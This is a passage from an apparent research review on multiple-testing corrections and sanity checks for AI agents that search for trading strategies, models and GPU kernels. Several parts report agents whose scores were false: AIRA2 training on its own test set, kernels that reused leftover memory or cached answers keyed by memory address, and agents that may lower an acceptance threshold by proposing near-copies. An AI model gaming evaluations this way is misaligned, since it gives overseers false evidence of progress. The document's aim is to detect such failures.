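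The PBO for the agent's 102 trials was only 0.01, even though the winner failed on the hidden years. Gençay attributes this to PBO measuring rank rather than profit. Most of the other strategies were losing money, so the winner could stay near the top after its gains had almost disappeared. Bailey and colleagues warn of this and recommend also reporting how often the selected strategy loses money on the testing half.

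Both halves of every split came from 2017 to 2021, so the PBO estimate could not reflect market changes after 2021. A low PBO means the ranking was stable within those five years.

PBO was more useful in some of Gençay's other searches:

| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio in the search | Sharpe ratio on hidden years | DSR | PBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
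| Claude Sonnet 5, US stocks | About 80 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, US stocks, five short searches | 18 each | Not given | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | Not given |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds covering several kinds of asset | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | Not given | 0.80 |

In the search over 39 funds, the PBO of 0.80 signaled the failure before anyone looked at the hidden years. The five short searches are harder to judge. All five winners made money in the hidden years, but buying and holding the stocks had a similar Sharpe ratio (0.60), and none of the winners came close to a DSR of 0.95. The winners may have had a real advantage that the data were too short to confirm.

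PBO can also be high when all the strategies are about equally good. The one that performs best on one half of the data will then often fall below the median on the other half, even though any of them would have been a sound choice.

### How much data a modest advantage needs

Demanding corrections will reject many real advantages unless there is a lot of data. The usual test statistic for a Sharpe ratio is approximately

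t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

and researchers commonly require a value of about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which would be respectable for a real fund, needs (2 ÷ 0.6)² years of data to get there, or about eleven. Even then it would reach 2 only about half the time, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

Searching over many strategies greatly increases the amount of data needed. Suppose that a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 was the best result of 100 independent trials and that the spread of scores was due to chance alone. The strategy would need about 48 years of data to reach a DSR of 0.95. If the researcher had proposed it in advance and tested nothing else, it would need between seven and eight years.

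Recording prices more often does not help. If a strategy trades once a month, splitting the same five years into hourly returns leaves the uncertainty about its annual Sharpe ratio almost unchanged. A firm that makes thousands of separate trades a day, however, can reach a very high Sharpe ratio and so build up convincing evidence in months.

One of the 39 funds Gençay discusses, a well-documented trend-following strategy, earned 55% over nine years of hidden data, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49. Its t-value was only about 1.5, so nine years were not enough to confirm the strategy. Another fund, a portfolio with random weights, earned 23% over the same period, so a profit on hidden data is not enough to show skill.

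### How often trading papers make these corrections

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of the 75 that included a trading test, only seven (9%) adjusted a result for the number of attempts, using a method such as the DSR or the reality check.

Another 23 papers reported a number of trials, more than Zhang had predicted. But 13 of them counted repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds, which shows how much a strategy's score varies, not how many strategies the researchers tried. Only the other ten gave the number needed to calculate the DSR. Altogether, 17 of the 75 papers (23%) either disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it.

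The tests were also short, with a median period of 12 months, and half the papers deducted no trading costs. Thirteen papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. Among 25 independent strategies with no skill, tested on one year of data, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. The 13 results weren't necessarily luck, since their test periods varied and some may have come from very small searches, but a reader who knows neither the number of trials nor the length of the test can't rule out luck.

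The papers came from one curated collection and may not represent the whole field. Language models classified the papers, although a script checked every quotation they relied on. A second round of classification on 18 papers agreed with the first about trial counts 89% of the time. Zhang also sells research tools in this area. The low figure for corrected results is still believable, because researchers who had made such a correction would have every reason to mention it.

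### Applying the idea to machine-learning scores

The expected-maximum formula does not depend on money or markets. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a model that is right 80% of the time, and none of them makes any difference. It scores each version on 1,000 test examples. The standard deviation of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If the scores were independent, we would expect the best of the 100 to reach 80 + 2.53 × 1.26, or about 83.2%. Many people would accept that three-point gain as real progress. With 10,000 test examples, the expected gain from luck would fall to one point.

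In practice the scores are correlated, because every version answers the same questions and mostly gets the same ones right. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.8, the expected gain from luck falls from 3.2 points to about 1.4, since only the noise that differs between versions can raise one version's score above the others. White's method handles this correlation well. An agent can save whether each version answered each question correctly, resample the questions instead of the days, and estimate how large the best gain would be by chance.

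The spread of scores can also overstate the noise in machine learning. In finance, most strategies have little or no skill, so the variation between their scores is a reasonable estimate of the noise. Machine-learning candidates can differ enormously in quality, and a few that barely work would inflate √V and push the threshold far too high. A better estimate comes from rerunning one unchanged candidate with different seeds, which measures the noise directly. If the scores from those reruns had a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, the best of 700 useless edits in a loop like Karpathy's would be expected to look about 0.003 bits per byte better than it was.

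Even that calculation treats the 700 edits as separate attempts, but a keep-or-discard loop builds each edit on the last successful one. Bailey and colleagues say that when earlier results guide a search, only its final outcome should go into the PBO table. Under that rule, Karpathy's 700 experiments would supply one column, and estimating the PBO would require running the whole search many times.

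Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a normal distribution describes scores near that limit poorly. For scores where lower is better, such as a loss, the threshold lies below the average instead of above it.

Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over finance researchers because they can often get new data. Finance researchers cannot collect a second market history for 2017 to 2021, but an agent's operators can usually write new test questions or retrain the winning model from new seeds. Gençay suggests scoring a coding agent's final choice on a separate, hidden set of tests and reporting that score with the number of candidates the agent tried on the visible tests. For an agent that tests many hypotheses, Gençay proposes limiting the expected share of false discoveries among those it accepts. Gençay has not tried either proposal outside finance.

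An agent that tests many candidates on fresh seeds still needs to correct for the number of candidates. In the nanoGPT speedrun's significance test, a worthless recipe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. If an agent tested 100 worthless recipes, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed.

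## Where do those corrections fail?

Both the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) assume that the code computed every score correctly. Gençay deliberately violated that assumption by giving one strategy the next day's returns. The strategy's DSR was 1.00, and its annual Sharpe ratio rose from 34.7 on the 2017–2021 data to 51.5 on the hidden 2022–2025 data.

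In the same experiment, strategies that didn't use future prices did much worse. One of them, a momentum strategy, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.07 and a DSR of 0.35. Only buying and holding the stocks (0.99) or an index fund (0.97) also had a DSR above 0.95. Anyone who chose by DSR alone would have picked the planted strategy, which nobody could trade because it used future prices.

### Why the planted strategy passed

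The DSR of 1.00 was correct only in that luck did not produce the score. The strategy would have done about as well in any other five years, as long as the code kept supplying the next day's return. Bailey and López de Prado designed the DSR to correct for selection luck and non-normal returns, not for coding errors.

A larger search would not have changed the result. Given the spread of scores in Gençay's 102-trial search, the luck threshold would have to rise from 1.21 to about 33 before the planted strategy failed. The threshold grows so slowly with the number of trials that reaching 33 would take a number of trials more than a thousand digits long.

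The strategy also passed the PBO test, because a strategy that uses tomorrow's return will rank first on both halves of any split.

Testing on hidden data did not expose the bug either, because the same code prepared the strategy's inputs for both periods. Researchers usually treat a fall in performance on hidden data as a sign that the strategy was selected by luck. Here performance rose, which would have looked reassuring.

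*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) describes a backtest as a joint test of whether the signal is real and whether the research process is sound. A high deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) makes luck an unlikely explanation for a good score, but it can't distinguish a real signal from a faulty process.

An unnoticed leak can also spoil the correction for every other strategy. Gençay left the planted strategy out of the trial ledger so that its score would not distort the threshold. Including it in the 102-trial search would have widened the spread of scores enough to raise the threshold from 1.21 to about 9, and only the leaky strategy would have passed. An agent that doesn't know about the leak has no reason to leave that trial out.

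Gençay calls the planted strategy "intentionally extreme" and says it does not represent the subtler timing errors that cause leakage in practice. An attentive person would immediately reject a Sharpe ratio of 34.7. The experiment shows that these corrections can miss a leak, but it gives little evidence of how often they miss an ordinary one.

### Timing faults that last for years

Testing on later data can also miss more ordinary faults. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model to pick stocks in the United States and China. They tested the models on each year from 2016 to 2024, training them only on earlier years. In the correct version, a model used information available by the close of one day and traded at the next day's opening price. They then introduced five faults, one at a time, and measured how each changed the Sharpe ratio after trading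 costs.

| Fault | Change for a linear model, US stocks, five-day forecasts | Range across all models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of recent prices also included the next three days | +19.4 | +4.7 to +21.8 (0 for a simple momentum rule) |
| Trades at the opening price used that day's high, low, close and volume | +21.7 | +4.3 to +26.2 |
| Inputs were scaled with statistics from the whole period | 0.0 | −0.1 to +0.4 |
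| Links between stocks came partly from future returns | −0.1 | −0.2 to +0.4 |
| Trades used the same closing price that the signal depended on | 0.0 | −0.3 to +0.5 |

The first two faults raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years for almost every model they affected. A researcher who held back the last few years for a final check would have found the same false gain there.

The other three faults made little difference on average. Some models appeared to gain as much as 0.5, but others lost up to 0.3, so much of the variation may be noise from retraining the models. This suggests that many timing faults are harmless, though faults with small effects also produce scores that wouldn't make anyone suspicious.

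Such faults are easy to introduce. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) gives the examples of attaching data to the wrong date, using company figures as later revised, and testing only on firms that survived. A language model may also have learned from its training data what happened in the test period, and inspecting the trading code cannot rule that out.

Gençay's own stock data contain a mild leak of this kind. The 453 companies come from a current list, which omits most companies that left the market during the test. Gençay points out that this should make the strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing. The same bias would make a positive result less convincing.

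### Small bugs and wrong reasons

A correction can reject a small false gain, but whether it does so depends on how the strategy would have scored without the bug. In Gençay's 102-trial search, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to reach a DSR of 0.95. Suppose that a bug adds 0.3 to one strategy's Sharpe ratio and the threshold stays at 1.21:

- A strategy with a correct score of 0.9 appears to score 1.2. Its DSR is 0.49, so it fails.
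- The best strategy, with a correct score of 1.69, appears to score 1.99. Its DSR rises from 0.86 to 0.96, so it passes.

The first strategy fails because luck alone could produce 1.2, not because the correction detected the bug. A researcher who concludes that the strategy needs more evidence may collect more data and run the same faulty code again.

More test data can make the problem worse, because it reduces the gain that luck can explain but not the gain from the bug. In the earlier example of 100 useless edits to a model, luck alone was expected to raise the best score by 3.2 percentage points on 1,000 test examples. If a bug added one point to the score of one edit, that gain would be too small to pass the correction. With 100,000 examples, luck would be expected to add only 0.3 points, and the false gain would pass easily.

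A bug that raises every score equally is even harder for the DSR to catch. The threshold depends on the number of trials and the spread of their scores, but not on their average score. If every strategy in Gençay's search had gained 0.3, the winner's score would have risen from 1.69 to 1.99 while the threshold stayed at 1.21.

Trading software can contain this kind of fault. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) examined Backtrader, a popular open-source backtesting program that divides the commission rate by 100 under its default settings. A user who enters 0.0018, meaning 0.18% per trade, pays only 0.0018%. The documentation mentions this obscurely, and the simulated profits look plausible.

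For a strategy that sells its whole portfolio and buys a new one every month, commissions at 0.18% should cost about 4.3% a year. With the default setting they cost about 0.04%. If the strategy's returns have an annual standard deviation of 10%, its Sharpe ratio is too high by about 0.4. Comparing the strategy with buying and holding would not remove the error, because an investor who rarely trades pays little commission at either rate. A search would also tend to favour strategies that trade often, since the error inflates their returns the most.

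Yin and colleagues note that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio in another program. In their tests, the differences were usually small after they fixed Backtrader. Across 15 strategies and five programs, average total returns differed by at most about 3.7%, and the choice of program never turned a positive Sharpe ratio negative.

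Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped without an error message after processing only 62 of 1,258 trading days. If a DSR calculation took the number of days from the calendar rather than the results, it would use 1,258 instead of 62, and the number inside Φ would be about 4.5 times too large.

### How a mediocre trial lowers the threshold

The luck threshold can also fail when every score is correct. In Gençay's first study, the system calculated the threshold after the search finished. In the follow-up, it updated the threshold after every trial and accepted a strategy only if its score exceeded both the best so far and the current threshold. Gençay shows that under this rule, a mediocre trial can make it easier for another strategy to pass.

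Write the threshold as B = √V × K(N), where V is the variance of the scores from N trials and K(N) is the factor that grows with the number of trials. Now add one trial whose score is exactly the average of the others:

1. The sum of squared differences from the average does not change, but the variance is now that sum divided by N instead of N − 1. This multiplies √V by √(1 − 1/N), which is approximately 1 − 1/(2N).
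2. For large N, K(N) is approximately √(2 ln N). Its derivative divided by K(N) itself is 1/(2N ln N), so one more trial raises it by about that proportion.
3. Adding the two proportional changes gives

Δ ln B ≈ −1/(2N) + 1/(2N ln N) = −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

The result is negative whenever N is greater than e (about 2.72). The spread shrinks faster than the count factor grows, so the threshold falls.

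Suppose a search has made 30 trials and their Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4. K(30) is about 2.07, so the threshold is 0.83. Adding a trial with an average Sharpe ratio would lower the threshold by 1.2% according to the formula, and by 1.0% according to the exact calculation. Adding 30 such trials would lower it to 0.66. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 would then pass, even though there was no new evidence about it.

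Gençay proposes two remedies. One is a variance floor, a minimum value for V that the researcher fixes before the search. The other is a threshold that never falls. With a variance floor of 0.12, the value Gençay used, the example works out as follows:

| Average trials added | Ordinary threshold | With a variance floor | With a threshold that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
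| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The floor has no effect until the variance drops below 0.12, at the tenth added trial. From then on, only K(N) changes, so the threshold rises again.

Gençay tested the remedies by inserting 30 mediocre near-copies into recordings of 12 real searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in its ordinary form, 0.05 with the floor, and not at all in the third version. After the near-copies were added, four of the 12 searches accepted a new best strategy with the ordinary threshold, but only one did with either remedy.

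Gençay set the variance floor at the tenth percentile of the variances in eight earlier searches, so someone working in a new field would need comparable records. The other remedy, a threshold that never falls, can discourage exploration because an unusually good or bad trial raises it permanently. If a bug produced an absurd score early in a search, the threshold would stay too high even after someone fixed the bug.

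There is little evidence that agents exploit the effect on purpose. Gençay counted a candidate as a near-copy if its returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier trial. With the ordinary threshold, the median share of near-copies was 65% when GPT-4.1 could not see the threshold and 69% when it could. With a threshold that could not fall, the median was 64%. These differences are in the direction Gençay predicted, but each figure comes from only three searches. An agent could also lower the threshold unintentionally by proposing one variation after another on the same idea.

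*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) instead calculates V from a standard formula for the chance error in a Sharpe ratio, so mediocre trials cannot reduce it. The formula was also necessary because most of the 545 trials in the paper's ledger were scored on something other than a Sharpe ratio. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above that of any strategy the paper tested.

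### When 100 trials are not 100 chances

Near-copies also violate the formula's assumption that the trials are independent. Gençay's follow-up used two measures to estimate the number of independent streams in about 100 trials. One gave the earlier figure of 6 to 8, and the other, the Kish effective size, gave between 10 and 32.

The Kish effective size uses the average correlation ρ̄ between pairs of trials:

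N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ̄)

With 100 trials and an average correlation of 0.04, it is about 20. If all the trials were identical, it would be 1.

The lower figure comes from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If a few directions account for nearly everything, the effective number is small. Nikolopoulos gives one version of this measure:

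K_eff = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The result equals the number of trials when the trials are all uncorrelated, and 1 when a single direction explains all of them.

The two measures can differ because positive and negative correlations cancel in an average. Suppose that 60 of 100 strategies are copies of one momentum rule and the other 40 do exactly the opposite. The average correlation is 0.03, so the Kish size is 25, while the eigenvalue measure is 1 because every strategy lies along a single direction. The search actually had two chances to find a high score, one for the rule and one for its opposite. Gençay's agents received hints that included both momentum and reversal, so cancellation like this may explain part of the gap.

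The choice of measure can decide whether a strategy passes. The next table applies typical values from the follow-up to the best strategy in the first study, keeping the spread of scores the same:

| Number of trials used | Threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 102, the full count | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 20, a typical Kish size | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 7, a typical eigenvalue result | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The strategy fails with the full count and passes with either effective count. Its Sharpe ratio on hidden data was only 0.18, so the full count was the better guide here. One case isn't enough to show which count is best, and an effective count may well be more accurate when a search contains many copies.

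Researchers disagree about how to count correlated trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an eigenvalue-based effective number of trials in its DSR. *VST* (2026) treats 852 correlated portfolios as independent and describes the resulting threshold as an upper bound. All 20 of its selected portfolios exceeded that threshold, so counting fewer trials would not have changed the outcome. *VST* could not calculate a full DSR because its records contained only each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, not the returns needed to calculate skewness and kurtosis.

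Gençay uses the full count while a search is running. Near-copies lower the spread and would also lower an effective count, so an agent could lower both parts of the threshold by repeating itself. The follow-up reports the effective count only after the search, when the agent can no longer react to it.

### What happened in 53 searches

The follow-up tested whether an agent would report fewer doubtful strategies if it had to meet the threshold during the search. It ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most with a budget of 100 candidates. The searches covered the 453 US stocks and the 39 funds, and an additional set used company accounts. Gençay fixed the main protocol before the first run.

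In 37 of the searches, the system applied the threshold. It accepted promising candidates provisionally and checked the best one again at the end, when the number of trials was higher. If that candidate failed, the system reported "no certifiable discovery". In the other 16 searches, the system applied no threshold and reported the strategy with the best score.

| | With the threshold | Without the threshold |
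|---|---|---|
| Searches | 37 | 16 |
| Reported a strategy | 1 | 16 |
| Reported "no certifiable discovery" | 36 | 0 |
| Held-out 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero | 0 | 0 |

To compare the two groups, Gençay also tested a strategy from each of the 36 searches that reported no discovery. For each search, this was the last strategy the system had provisionally accepted, or the starting strategy if it had accepted none. On US stocks, the strategies from searches without a threshold had a median held-out Sharpe ratio of −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 5.

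The threshold also saved money by ending some searches early. Three searches stopped once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. They ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search with the same model. Both the short and full searches ended with no certifiable discovery.

Without the threshold, the system always presented a strategy, even though none had convincing support on hidden data. Adding the threshold stopped it from presenting one in nearly every case.

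The results do not show how well the threshold separates good strategies from bad ones, because a system that rejected every strategy would have produced almost the same table. The one strategy that passed came from the search with the strongest in-sample record, which Gençay takes as a sign that the threshold discriminates. But its held-out Sharpe ratio was 0.58, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54, so we can't tell whether accepting it was right.

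The other 36 decisions are just as hard to judge. The confidence intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would have an interval entirely above zero only about a quarter of the time. Some of the rejected strategies may have been good, and Gençay acknowledges that the study could not measure this because it included no strategy with a known real advantage.

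The 53 searches also provide less evidence than 53 independent searches would. They shared market data and starting strategies, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly chose identical strategies in different runs. If the searches had been independent and no strategy had any skill, the chance that all 53 intervals included zero would have been only about 7%.

Even a threshold that correctly rejects lucky results may not improve an agent's final output, because it can also reject small real gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared acceptance rules on tasks outside finance, including classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. It ran each rule with eight random seeds on four combinations of model and task. The alternatives to accepting any higher score included a significance test and a rule that confirmed a selected change before accepting it. None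 of the rules it tested improved the runs as a whole.

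## Which sanity checks catch which bugs?

Statistical corrections assume that every score was computed correctly, so finding a bug requires a test whose right result is known before the code runs. Eklund and colleagues' analysis of resting brains was one such test. Many others are simpler, and some take only seconds. Each check misses some bugs, however, and one that catches the log-loss of zero may miss the strategy that used the next day's returns or the kernel that returned leftover memory.

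### Predictions that should score badly

The easiest test is to give the scoring code predictions that contain no information. In the chatbot competition, giving each outcome a probability of one third should produce a log-loss of about 1.099. Random predictions should do worse, with an average loss of 1.5 if the three probabilities are drawn at random from all the sets that add up to 1. The agent's code would have returned 0.0 both times, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues showed with arbitrary predictions. It would also have returned 0.0 on a holdout.

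A model that always gives the most common answer should have an accuracy equal to that answer's share of the test set, and a constant prediction should have an AUC of 0.5.

For GPU code, the equivalent check is to run a kernel that does nothing. The faulty evaluation of Sakana AI's kernels would have accepted such a kernel, which would have revealed the fault. A kernel that returns all zeros would miss this fault, because writing the zeros erases the leftover answer and the evaluation then correctly rejects the kernel. The all-zeros kernel is still worth running because it exposes tolerances that are too loose, like those Agarwal and colleagues found in KernelBench.

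Scoring a constant prediction does not detect any kind of leakage, because a prediction that ignores the inputs cannot benefit from a leak. It also does not detect labels matched to the wrong examples, because the score stays the same.

### Limits on plausible scores

A kernel cannot run faster than its hardware allows. Its shortest possible time is the larger of two figures:

operations ÷ peak computing speed, and bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed

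The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The task needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. Any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is therefore wrong. Real kernels rarely get close to this limit, so a time just above it is worth checking too.

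In January 2026, an impossible speed exposed a bad kernel that had passed its correctness test. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes the kernel, which the start-up's agent wrote for an AMD chip and which appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch. It finished in 0.020 milliseconds, implying about 1.7 quadrillion operations a second. That is about ten times the chip's peak by AMD's own figure of about 163 trillion, although Wafer puts it at roughly 1,000 times.

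Perfect scores in machine learning deserve suspicion, much as Gençay advises suspecting the information behind any trading strategy with a two-digit Sharpe ratio. When AIRA2 trained on its own test set for the pronoun task, its best run scored 1.0 and its average was 0.995, against a best published score of 0.962. On a test of 104 questions, going from 0.962 to 1.0 takes only four more right answers, so the gain could pass for ordinary progress, but a rule to inspect every perfect score would have led someone to check the code.

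Such comparisons take almost no compute, so they can run on every candidate, but they miss any false gain small enough to be plausible. A flagged score should prompt an inspection rather than an automatic rejection, because some tasks are easy enough that a perfect score is legitimate.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) credits the idea to Tsong Yueh Chen in the late 1990s. It suits scientific software because the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any particular input. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes the relation as

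f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

Here f is the program, X is the input, g is the change to the input, and h is the change that should follow in the output. In *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020), the program plans the operation of an oil pipeline. The developers could not say what the ideal schedule was, but they knew the program should schedule less operation in the afternoon if electricity became more expensive then.

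A tester could try three changes on a log-loss function:

- Put the examples and their predictions in a new order. The loss should stay the same.
- Enter every example twice. The loss should stay the same.
- Raise the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. The loss should fall.

The agent's faulty code always returns 0.0, so it passes the first two tests and fails only the third. Tests that check only for unchanged scores would have missed the bug.

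Metamorphic tests work especially well on look-ahead. If you change all the prices after a certain day and rerun the strategy, its positions up to that day should stay the same. The leaky strategy fails this test because its position on the last unchanged day depends on the next day's return. The test catches mild leaks as well as extreme ones and needs no statistics. A similar test would protect Karpathy's autoresearch. If you change one token in the validation text, the model's predicted probabilities for that position and all earlier ones should stay the same. They will change if a code edit has given the model access to the token it is supposed to predict.

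The tests miss flaws that were already in the data when it reached the code, such as the omission of failed companies from a list. The memory-reuse kernel can also pass the tests. Doubling one of two matrices should double their product, but the faulty evaluation runs the reference version on the doubled matrix first, which leaves the doubled answer in memory for the kernel to reuse.

*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, reports that metamorphic tests of programs for solving partial differential equations found faults that special-value testing, which uses inputs with known answers, could not. The tests run quickly, but someone who knows the subject has to think of the relations to test and may miss important ones. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) points out that a failed test also doesn't show where the fault is.

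### Swapped order, cleared memory and identical reruns

*Kevin* (2025) found the memory-reuse bug in KernelBench while preparing to train a kernel-writing model on the benchmark. A kernel that computed only part of its output could pass, because the rest of the reference answer was still in memory. The fix was to run the candidate before the reference, so that a kernel that does nothing returns whatever happened to be in memory and fails.

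Swapping the order may not be enough if the evaluation repeats the test on the same input, since the reference answer from the previous round could still be in memory. Using new random inputs each time removes that risk. Filling the output memory with an invalid value beforehand also removes it, because any part the kernel fails to write will stand out. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) uses new inputs for its correctness tests and clears the chip's cache before every timed run. It also shifts the memory addresses each time, because some agents' kernels had stored an answer and used the address to recognise when to return it.

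These checks might not have exposed the bug in Wafer's kernel. The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip has, and an older version of AMD's software let it run anyway. It then read whatever lay beyond the limit. Its output was supposed to be 16,384 proportions that add up to 1, so they average about 0.00006. The test allowed errors of 0.001, so almost any set of tiny numbers passed. Wafer now runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit.

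*AutoKernel* (2026) also requires identical outputs, from three runs. This check runs after faster ones, including a trial on a small input that takes less than a second. *RESOLVE* (2026) compares a fingerprint of all the memory after each run, so it can also detect differences outside the output. Bit-for-bit comparison can reject correct kernels, because some add numbers in a varying order and get slightly different rounding errors. It also passes a kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time.

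A few extra runs per kernel are practical if the system tests only the winners. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a long agent run in which ordinary code automatically rechecked each new best kernel. Of those it checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. Every evaluation had already included the benchmark's own correctness test, so the 1.8% roughly indicates how much such a test can miss.

### New seeds

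Retraining a winner from new random seeds shows how much of its lead came from luck. If the scores have a standard deviation of s between seeds, and somebody trains the old and new versions n times each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). For a gain of d to be twice its standard error,

n = 8 × (s/d)²

A gain as large as the spread between seeds needs eight runs of each version, and a gain half that size needs 32.

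The random seed used to split the data can matter as much as the one used for training. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) uses smartphone data to predict an outcome that only seven of 38 people had. Across six random splits of the same people, the AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82, so someone who ran only one split could have reported either figure.

None of the three bugs would disappear with new seeds, although a log-loss of exactly 0.0 every time ought to look odd.

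### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the inputs and the right answers, so a model trained on the shuffled data should do no better than chance. In *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, the expected results are an AUC of about 0.5 and a Matthews correlation of about 0, the value when predictions are unrelated to the truth. A much better score suggests leakage or an error in training or evaluation. This test catches the log-loss bug, which returns 0.0 where the loss should be at least about 1.1.

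Many shuffles together give a significance test, which *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) uses to judge whether a classifier has found a real pattern. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

The shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends rerunning the entire analysis after each shuffle, including preprocessing and selection. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* shows why, using simulated data with no effect. Selecting the best of eight candidates first and shuffling the labels only for that candidate produced a false effect in 24% of datasets, compared with 4% when the selection was repeated after every shuffle. Each rate comes from at most 30 datasets, so both are imprecise, but the difference is in the direction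 we would expect if the selected candidate scored well partly by luck.

A shuffled-label average below chance is also a warning. The same paper predicts depression from the movements of 55 people, and in an earlier version the shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 0.471. The code divided people into groups with similar shares of patients, then kept those groups when it shuffled the labels, which lost the balance. Redrawing the groups after each shuffle brought the average close to 0.5. The error had made the real result look more significant than it was. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a similar imbalance lowered the average to 0.41 when the AUC was calculated from the pooled predictions of all the groups. This is probably because a test group with more than its share of positives leaves fewer for training, so the model gives everyone in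 that group lower scores.

An average of exactly 0.5 does not show that the pipeline is sound. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) classifies Parkinson's disease from walking data collected at three sites. One site had only patients and another had only healthy people, so a model could do well by recognising the site.

| Labels | Average AUC |
|---|---|
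| Real | 0.908 |
| Shuffled across all sites | 0.498 |
| Shuffled only within each site | 0.867 |

The ordinary shuffle broke the link between diagnosis and everything else, including site, so its result looked reassuring. The shuffle within sites left 98 of the 133 labels unchanged. Its high AUC shows that these data can barely distinguish a model that relies on site from one that detects disease. It doesn't prove that the model relied on site, because the 98 unchanged labels also still match any real signs of disease.

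When a dataset has several records per person, the label shuffle needs to keep each person's records together. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) does this by shuffling diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's records get the same diagnosis. If a model still beats chance on the shuffled data, it must be recognising individuals.

Testing with random labels cannot reveal some leaks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) separates leaks that use the test labels, such as selecting features on the whole dataset, from those that use only the test inputs, such as scaling the data with averages from the whole dataset. The inputs cannot help predict random labels, so the second kind has no effect in this test.

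The main drawback is the time spent retraining. In a paper on *bioLeak*, a software package for detecting leakage, Korkmaz (2026) estimates that 200 retrained shuffles per dataset would have increased the running time of one simulation study from 75 minutes to more than 100 hours. A faster version trains the model once and shuffles only the labels used to score it, but it raised false alarms on 7.8% of clean datasets instead of the intended 5%. It also can't distinguish a leak from a real signal, and it flagged 84% of the clean pipelines when the data contained one.

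### Noise through the whole pipeline

A stronger null test replaces the data with noise at the start, before calculating any features, and then runs the whole pipeline on it. The look-ahead strategy is an example of why it matters when the noise goes in.

Suppose somebody calculates the strategy's features from real prices and then shuffles the returns it is supposed to predict. The "next day's return" in its inputs no longer matches the return it earns, so its expected profit is zero and it looks innocent. Now suppose they generate random prices and calculate the features from those. The strategy again knows the next day's return. If it buys before every rise and sells short before every fall, it earns the absolute size of each day's move. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, its daily profit has

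mean = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ and standard deviation = σ√(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60σ

The annual Sharpe ratio is therefore about 1.32 × √252, or 21, on prices that nobody could predict.

Testing on noise can also reveal trading costs that are set too low. A strategy with no skill should lose, on average, what it pays to trade. In the earlier example of Backtrader's commission setting, the strategy should lose about 4.3% a year but would lose only 0.04%. Over 100 years of simulated prices with an annual standard deviation of 10%, the average annual return has a standard error of one percentage point, so the missing loss would be easy to detect.

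Random text can be used to check whether a language model has access to the answers. If each character is chosen independently and uniformly at random from 16 letters, and each letter takes one byte, an autoresearch model can't average below 4 bits per byte on a long sample unless it has access to the characters it is supposed to predict.

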